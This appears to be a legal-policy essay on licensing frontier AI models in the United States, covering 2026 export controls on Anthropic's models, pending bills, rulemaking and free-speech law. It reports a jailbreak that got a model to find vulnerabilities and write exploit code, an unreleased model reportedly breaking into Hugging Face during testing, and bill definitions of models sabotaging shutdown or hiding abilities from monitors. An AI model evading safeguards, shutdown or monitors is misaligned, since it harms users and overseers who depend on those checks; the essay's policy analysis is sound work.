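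Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restriction on Fable stayed in place. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

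The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which additional partners should receive Mythos, so the government kept some influence over access after the legal requirement ended.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported way around Fable's safeguards, though it also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also begun setting up round-the-clock monitoring of reports of such flaws and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how serious each flaw is. The proposed criteria are how much the flaw adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find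 it.

Anthropic also made four promises to the government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and have its engineers help them test. It would quickly report serious flaws and patterns of misuse. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. A licensing agency might well write the first two promises into a deployment card. But these promises came out of private talks, and the company's announcement lists no penalty for breaking them.

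### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one in Fable. The government learned of their report.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's version of events, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated a grave vulnerability that could make a cyber weapon operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks presented the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety.

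Anthropic denied that the flaw was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the evening of the letter, the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, new releases would stop across the industry.

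Two weeks later Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable from the public while leaving eight other models on sale protected hardly anyone from the attack in the report. Officials may have worried instead that the same jailbreak would unlock more dangerous abilities that the weaker models lack. Repeating the reported examples on other models can't rule that out, although Anthropic said nobody had yet found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks.

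Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not, as The Wall Street Journal's reporting had suggested, on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since even the best safeguards in the industry might be too weak for a model this capable. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason for the decision.

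### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The government limited the release of OpenAI's next model without a formal order. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported for CNN on 25 June that the White House had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI and the administration both considered the model on a par with Mythos. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

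According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on reporting by The Information, the staged release came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman to warn the company not to go ahead until more agencies approved.

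OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, the same day Anthropic received its partial permission. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

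The government needs no statute to make a request, and OpenAI was free to refuse. But Commerce had just made a rival withdraw its best product, so refusing would have been risky. OpenAI would also have had trouble challenging in court a request it had accepted, which gives officials a reason to prefer requests to orders. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, another post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that an anonymous source told Axios the government stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability. It also quotes a commentator who observed that such limits slow the release of models but not their development, so the best models inside a company may pull further ahead of what the public can use.

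### Weights, outputs and remote access

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions on which Lutnick's first letter was based. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

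The second provision is limited to listed countries, so it is hard to reconcile with an order that also covered civilians in countries such as Portugal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The first provision has no list of countries, but it concerns technologies that several departments have identified together. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and maintained that none was required, which a future challenger could dispute.

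Both provisions also require an export. This normally means sending something abroad, but under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If Heron's training code were controlled and Northgate showed it to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, the law would treat this as an export to Canada. Whether Anthropic exported anything by letting foreigners use Fable depends on what they are considered to have received.

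Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers model weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. But Anthropic kept the weights on its servers and never gave them to customers. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected foreign employees who worked with them directly, possibly including people the company needed to repair the flaw. Commerce added certain weights to its control list in January 2025 but didn't enforce the control and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

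Customers do receive the model's outputs, so a release clearly takes place. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Heron explained to a user abroad how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be controlled technology. This seems a sound argument for restricting particular answers, but it's a weak one for blocking an entire model, because most of the model's answers are about ordinary subjects such as spreadsheets and homework. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

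Lutnick's letter also didn't rely on this theory. It named the two models but didn't mention any outputs or identify the controlled items they would help someone build.

The letter actually cut off remote access to the running model, and the department's own past positions weaken the case for controlling that access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology isn't one either.

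The House of Representatives evidently believed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). A narrower Senate version, described in IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, covers only listed items that a "foreign person of concern" reaches through cloud infrastructure. It might not cover an ordinary customer who sends questions to a chatbot.

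Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model amounts to a release of the technology, because it can let a rival extract the model's abilities through distillation. A foreign developer can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run and people can barely read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, answering a user's questions shouldn't count as releasing a model just because the answers could be used for distillation. The analogy is good, but the exclusion applies to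 foreigners inside the United States, and a company that sends object code abroad still exports it. For users abroad, the argument has to rest on the simpler point that no program was sent to them.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exception for published software, which frees widely disseminated programs from the export regulations. This argument looks less convincing, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable but none of them could obtain a copy. Anthropic would have had to argue that it had published the program, while its main argument was that customers never received it. The exception fits an open-weight release much better. An agency relying on export law might therefore have more power over a model on Northgate's servers than over one whose weights Northgate had published, although the published model would be far harder to recall.

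The Harvard essay describes the central step in the legal framework as a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein called the framework "facially plausible" but also doubted that remote use of a model is an export, so the two partly agree. Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its reasoning, while the essay came later and could work from the text. The essay has the better case on the order Commerce wrote. Rozenshtein's most original argument, about outputs, would support a different order.

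In November 2026, BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau required a licence to send the chips to such data centres, so the legal basis was still the movement of a physical item. BIS also published the rule and invited comments. There is no equivalent shipment to regulate when Northgate runs Heron on servers in Virginia.

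### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for trial lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had been building its product around Fable, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could never recover the ground it lost during the shutdown.

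Legion argued that the directive exceeded the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which Congress had excluded from the president's emergency powers. Legion voluntarily dropped the case in early July, days after the controls ended, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The government therefore never had to answer these arguments before a judge, and *Legion LegalTech v. United States* set no precedent. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, warned that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

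The next challenger would be at a disadvantage because Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge agencies and on which *Loper Bright* rests. A court can still stop an agency that clearly exceeds its statutory powers or violates the Constitution, but this is harder to prove than an ordinary legal error. The government can also lift an order before a judge rules on it, and 18 days was easily short enough for that.

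### Licensing without rules

Critics with different politics came to similar conclusions about the summer's letters and requests. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the president now decides, without a statute, what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. It warns that an administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

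In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that the current arrangement may be worse than an FDA for AI, which the paper's publisher, the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes. A formal agency would at least have to give public reasons tied to specific risks, accept appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. Nobody outside the talks knows what made Fable too dangerous to sell or what would make the next model safe enough. The comparison is persuasive on procedure but less so on burden, because the FDA reviews every new drug, while the White House is known to have held back only a few models, for weeks.

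The administration's defenders can cite GPT-5.6 as evidence that it was responding to dangerous abilities and not just punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But a divided appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

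Is-informed letters also have a practical defence: they take effect the same day, while a model with new hacking abilities can appear within weeks and Congress had provided no procedure for dealing with such a model. Just Security observes that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to send such private letters. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security, and that the June order provides the current framework, though he expects further rules on releases.

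S&P Global reports that when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that the industry had now learned of the bureau's power "to limit the dissemination of the models" of any developer that strays from the order's pathway. The order's review is formally voluntary, but the head of the export-control bureau has told developers what may happen if they skip it, which is close to what the critics allege. Northgate would probably submit Heron, even though it wouldn't know whether a court would uphold the threat. No court has yet ruled on whether letting a foreigner use a model is an export.

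## What new federal legislation would have to provide

Congress could settle the export question by expressly authorizing an agency to stop a release. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

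Two other proposals are known mainly from press reports. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft, which Politico obtained and Reuters summarised in October.

None of the three published bills would require an official to judge every new model safe before it goes on sale. The two drafts, as reported, would let the government block a model but would not require every developer to get a permit. A licensing statute could still borrow many of their provisions.

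### Who could block a model, and why

| Proposal | Who decides | What allows a block | What the developer provides | What a court does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Risk reports to the government; full access for a private assessor | Reviews the secretary's reasons for a final order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy secretary runs the tests | Failure to take part or to hand over material | Code, training data, weights and training details, on request | Not specified |
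| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident that has already happened | Incident reports; preserved weights and usage records | Reviews the order on appeal |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The government, with details unsettled | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Not reported | Hears the company's challenge |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or huge losses | Test findings; access for independent evaluators | Decides whether to suspend the model |

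The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The secretary's power covers development and internal use as well as deployment. If Heron could help a novice make a nerve agent, the secretary could act before Northgate released it, provided the risk was imminent.

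Anthropic's draft uses the same figures but a shorter list of dangers. According to Reuters, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, so Heron's help with one apparently wouldn't count.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill looks most like a licence, but it does not let the energy secretary refuse a release because of bad test results. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme and handing over whatever the department requested. The programme produces a report, and Heron could fail every test and still go on sale as long as Northgate had cooperated. A hostile secretary could still delay the release by repeatedly asking for more material, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests.

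The AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to shut their systems down at any time. But the homeland security secretary could not order a company to stop running a model or cut off particular users until something had gone wrong, such as the model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

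That bill has surprising gaps. It covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, Heron would be exempt in its first year on the market, unless the department used its power to change the definition. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's unreleased model was undergoing such a test when it broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, days before the bill. The bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

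### Who would inspect the developer

The licence that the FRONTIER Act creates is for inspectors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The Department of Commerce would license these organisations after checking their methods and their independence from the industry.

The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. They would be adequate if each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The company would have 14 days to respond with its planned corrections, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether those corrections were enough. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

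Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if the models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives assessors a reason to be strict. But the bill also protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence would be nearly the only penalty they faced.

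A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to be covered. One that spent $20 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would avoid the assessor, although the secretary could still issue it an emergency order. This exemption is strange because the bill otherwise covers internal use closely.

Anthropic's draft would require evaluators only to register with the Commerce Department, not to hold a licence. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop anything.

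### Prospects after the midterms

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed by year's end. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill after its referral to committee in September 2025. All three bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

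Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone votes.

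A presidential veto is quite possible. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and encouraged it to police itself. In September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that focused on measures such as safety audits but left room for later regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says there are openings for bipartisan legislation, but its scope and timing are uncertain.

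Some lawmakers want to go further than licensing. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Under such a law, a developer could not get permission for a model that met the definition of superintelligence, whatever safety evidence it offered. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a milder bill that would have NIST develop guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents.

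### State laws

The main state laws on frontier models do not require developers to get a licence or other official approval before releasing a model. California's SB 53 centres on published safety frameworks, risk disclosures and whistleblower protection, according to *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025), which appeared shortly before the bill passed. New York's law, described earlier, also relies on publication and reporting.

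The FRONTIER Act would override much of the states' legislation on frontier AI. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI.

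The section also covers any requirement that a developer obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of release, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore prevent states from licensing frontier models on safety grounds, and it would not create a federal licence to replace theirs.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. Yeni Şafak says this contradicts the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two conflict only if the draft would not count as a strong law. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws, but the Hawley–Blumenthal and Kill Switch bills have no clause that does so.

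On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and states could be stricter. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill text was still not out a week later, and that Lieu would reject a federal limit on how strict states can be. State lawmakers have reason to distrust such a limit. The same outlet's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Republican AI safety bill in Utah that died this year after the administration opposed it, even though Congress had passed nothing in its place.

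Disclosure rules work well as a federal minimum that states can add to, because Northgate can usually write one report that satisfies the strictest state. The case for a single national rule is much stronger for release licences. If California required Northgate to keep detailed logs of Heron users' requests and another state required it to delete them, Northgate could not sell the same version of Heron in both states.

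### Technical conditions that can change

A licensing statute must specify the agency's power but can leave the technical details open. Clear authorisation would satisfy the major questions doctrine, and an express grant of discretion helps the agency defend its rules after *Loper Bright*. Congress must also give the agency what courts call an intelligible principle to guide its choices.

Congress could authorise an agency to set conditions reasonably necessary to prevent specified harms, covering training algorithms, the security and publication of weights, inference, run-time safeguards and scaffolding. The agency would then decide by rule which tests to run and how well a classifier must perform. The Atomic Energy Act similarly requires adequate protection of public health and safety and leaves most of the engineering requirements to the nuclear regulator. Naming a particular safeguard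 in the statute would be risky because developers might abandon that design within a year while the legal duty to use it remained.

On this point, the bills differ most in how they allow thresholds to change. The FRONTIER Act starts with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lets Commerce raise it but never lower it. That looks like a mistake, because Anthropic has trained some frontier models below the threshold. The bill also directs officials to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the number. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could propose any new definition, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it. The Kill Switch Act is the most flexible, because the department must revisit its definitions every year and may change them in either direction.

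Flexibility may let an agency gradually extend its reach to ordinary software. Congress could limit this risk by fixing the list of harms in the statute while letting the agency adjust the thresholds and tests.

### How long a rule takes

An agency usually makes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and then issuing a final version that answers the important ones. The White House reviews significant rules twice, for up to 90 days before the proposal is published and up to 90 days before the final version is. The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. Together these stages can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the proposal and work through the comments. A major rule then normally takes effect after another 60 days.

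A rule tailored to one model could easily be out of date before anyone had to comply with it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If an agency had sent the White House a finished proposal on the day Fable 5 came out, and both reviews had run to the limit, the final rule would have appeared between early January and early February 2027.

The bills set tighter deadlines. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to issue its main rules through the ordinary comment procedure, so the White House would have to finish its reviews in less than the 90-day maximum. The Kill Switch Act allows only 90 days for the rules. A 30-day comment period would leave Commerce 60 days for all the drafting and both reviews, which seems unrealistic for an agency that has never regulated AI models.

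Writing the rules is also only the first stage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after Commerce had licensed the first one with room for a client. That would be about 18 months after enactment, even if Commerce met its deadline and issued the licence the same day. The secretary's emergency power would be available at once because it doesn't depend on these rules.

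A licensing agency can avoid part of the delay by writing rules about outcomes and putting the details in individual licences, since agencies generally don't need public comment to decide an individual case. For example, a general rule might require protection against theft, and Heron's licence might specify which employees could access the weights. Relying too heavily on individual licences would bring back the problem of the summer of 2026, when each company had to learn the government's requirements in private talks.

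### When an agency can skip public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a rule without first taking public comment when it has "good cause", meaning that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must explain why, and courts read the exception narrowly. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court allowed the exception for rules that let officials revoke the certificates of pilots considered security threats, because of the possible danger to aircraft and people.

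An agency would have a fairly good case for skipping public comment if testers discovered that several models on sale could disable hospital networks, but a poor one if it had known of the problem for eight months and simply started late. Courts tend not to accept a statutory deadline as good cause on its own, so the Kill Switch Act's 90 days wouldn't necessarily excuse the department from seeking comment.

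A separate exception covers military and foreign affairs functions. It might apply to a rule that carries out an agreement with China on the most dangerous models. It would fit much less well if the government argued only that AI matters to international competition, because that argument would exempt almost every rule about an important industry. Courts usually look for a direct connection to foreign affairs, and some have required evidence that public comment would cause undesirable international consequences.

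Neither exception removes the need for reasons.

### What a court would review

Courts normally set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to its choice. The government had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it concluded that the belts would not work well enough, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court sent the decision back to the agency.

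If an agency refused Heron a licence because the model could find software vulnerabilities, it would have to explain to a court what the tests measured, why Northgate's classifier was inadequate, and why equally capable models could stay on sale. The judge wouldn't rerun the tests. Courts defer most to agencies on scientific predictions, so a judge would probably accept a careful explanation even if other experts disagreed. Commerce's unexplained letter to Anthropic would have been hard to defend under this standard, which didn't apply to it.

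The FRONTIER Act would apply it, but only after a delay. The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The company would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

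A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings. The company can ask the federal district court in Washington to review the secretary's reasons only after a final order is issued. The June controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so if Commerce had imposed them under this bill, Anthropic could have demanded the evidence but might never have got an ordinary court review.

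The bill allows immediate claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could immediately challenge a particular order on free speech grounds. Permit schemes that restrict speech usually need to provide prompt access to a court.

Under Anthropic's draft, Heron would stay on sale until Commerce convinced a judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could be off the market while Northgate made its case. Anthropic's approach protects better against a vindictive official, but Northgate could publish Heron's weights before the judge ruled, and no later order could retrieve them. A short emergency suspension that expired unless a judge confirmed it within several days would handle both dangers better than either proposal.

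Both proposals would also restrict the government's other powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would block another recall like Fable's if the government acknowledged that risk as its reason. An official who cited foreign intelligence instead, or gave no reason, might still try to use export controls.

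### Notice, reasons and appeal

The Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes away property, and a licence can count as property. An application for a licence usually doesn't, unless the law entitles the applicant to approval. Northgate therefore has a strong claim once Heron meets the published requirements if the statute provides that the agency *shall* approve any model that meets them, but a weak claim if the agency merely *may* approve it.

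Under ordinary administrative law, an agency must promptly notify an applicant of a refusal and briefly state the grounds. Before it suspends or revokes a licence, it must generally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless the holder acted wilfully or public safety requires faster action. A licensing statute should add a deadline for the first decision and an appeal to someone who did not make that decision.

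The Kill Switch Act allows only a limited appeal. A company has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to give it written reasons, only to report to Congress. The short window makes sense when a model is out of control, but this would be a poor procedure for an ordinary licence refusal.

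Classified evidence can also be hard for a company to dispute. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An AI regulator that relied on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark could follow that rule and still leave Northgate unable to dispute the score that decided its case.

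The FRONTIER Act goes further and gives the developer all the information the secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified material. Intelligence agencies would probably object. Congress could let company staff with security clearances see the test and require an unclassified summary for everyone else.

### Trade secrets

An application for Heron might include training code, weights and the results of failed experiments, all of which would be valuable to Northgate's rivals. The leading case on such material is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned health and safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation when it discloses them or uses them to help a competitor.

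Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on the law in force when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking of property. After Congress changed the law in 1978, companies knew how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto could accept those terms in exchange for registration, or keep its secrets and not sell the product in the United States.

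Before anyone applies for a license, an AI licensing law should specify who may see each kind of material, what they may use it for and what they may publish. Changing these terms later could be extremely expensive, because the algorithms behind a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars.

Even clear terms may not justify every demand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to a programme that took part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest. It observed that raisins are "not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A regulator would therefore want to show that Heron was dangerous, as pesticides are. This should be easier for a model that can break into hardened networks than for a modest chatbot just above a compute threshold.

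The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over the most sensitive material but contains no confidentiality rules of its own. General laws would still punish officials who leaked trade secrets and let agencies withhold those secrets from public records requests. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would exempt assessors' reports from such requests, allow redactions in the public versions, and let developers impose reasonable security measures on assessors. But it would allow state attorneys general to receive the reports, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

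The safest arrangement is often to leave the material with the developer. An inspector can test Heron's weights inside Northgate's own secure facility and take away only the results. The agency would need its own trusted software and a way to confirm that these were the weights Northgate intended to release, but it wouldn't have to protect a second copy from foreign spies.

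## How free-speech law treats code, weights and model outputs

Even a statute that has fair procedures and protects trade secrets well could fail under the First Amendment. A court would first ask whether a licence condition restricts speech at all, which lawyers call the question of coverage. If the condition doesn't restrict speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it, and almost any safety rule has one. If it does, the government has to justify the restriction, and how hard that is depends on the kind of rule.

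Most appeals court cases on whether free-speech law covers code have involved encryption programs, DVD software or files for printing guns. A judge considering Heron would have to reason from those cases.

### Encryption, DVDs and printed guns

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other academics. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him to get a licence, and he sued. In 1996 President Clinton moved this licensing to the Commerce Department, under the same export regulations that Commerce used against Anthropic 30 years later.

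In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people as well as computers to read, and that cryptographers use it to state their methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that the First Amendment doesn't cover code because code can control a machine. The majority rejected this argument, noting that computers would soon respond to spoken commands and that this would not entitle the government to license what people say.

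The holding covered only encryption software in source code, as cryptographers use it. The Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle didn't involve any and nobody had submitted evidence about how cryptographers used it. Mark and Scher misread the holding as also denying protection to object code, which matters because their argument about weights relies on comparing them to object code.

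*Bernstein* isn't a precedent either. On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the decision, the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (Ninth Circuit, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing later became moot. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A trial judge there could find the withdrawn opinion persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

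Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use scores that most people can't read. A court considers what the code does at a later step, when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid, because the department had just amended them. *Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

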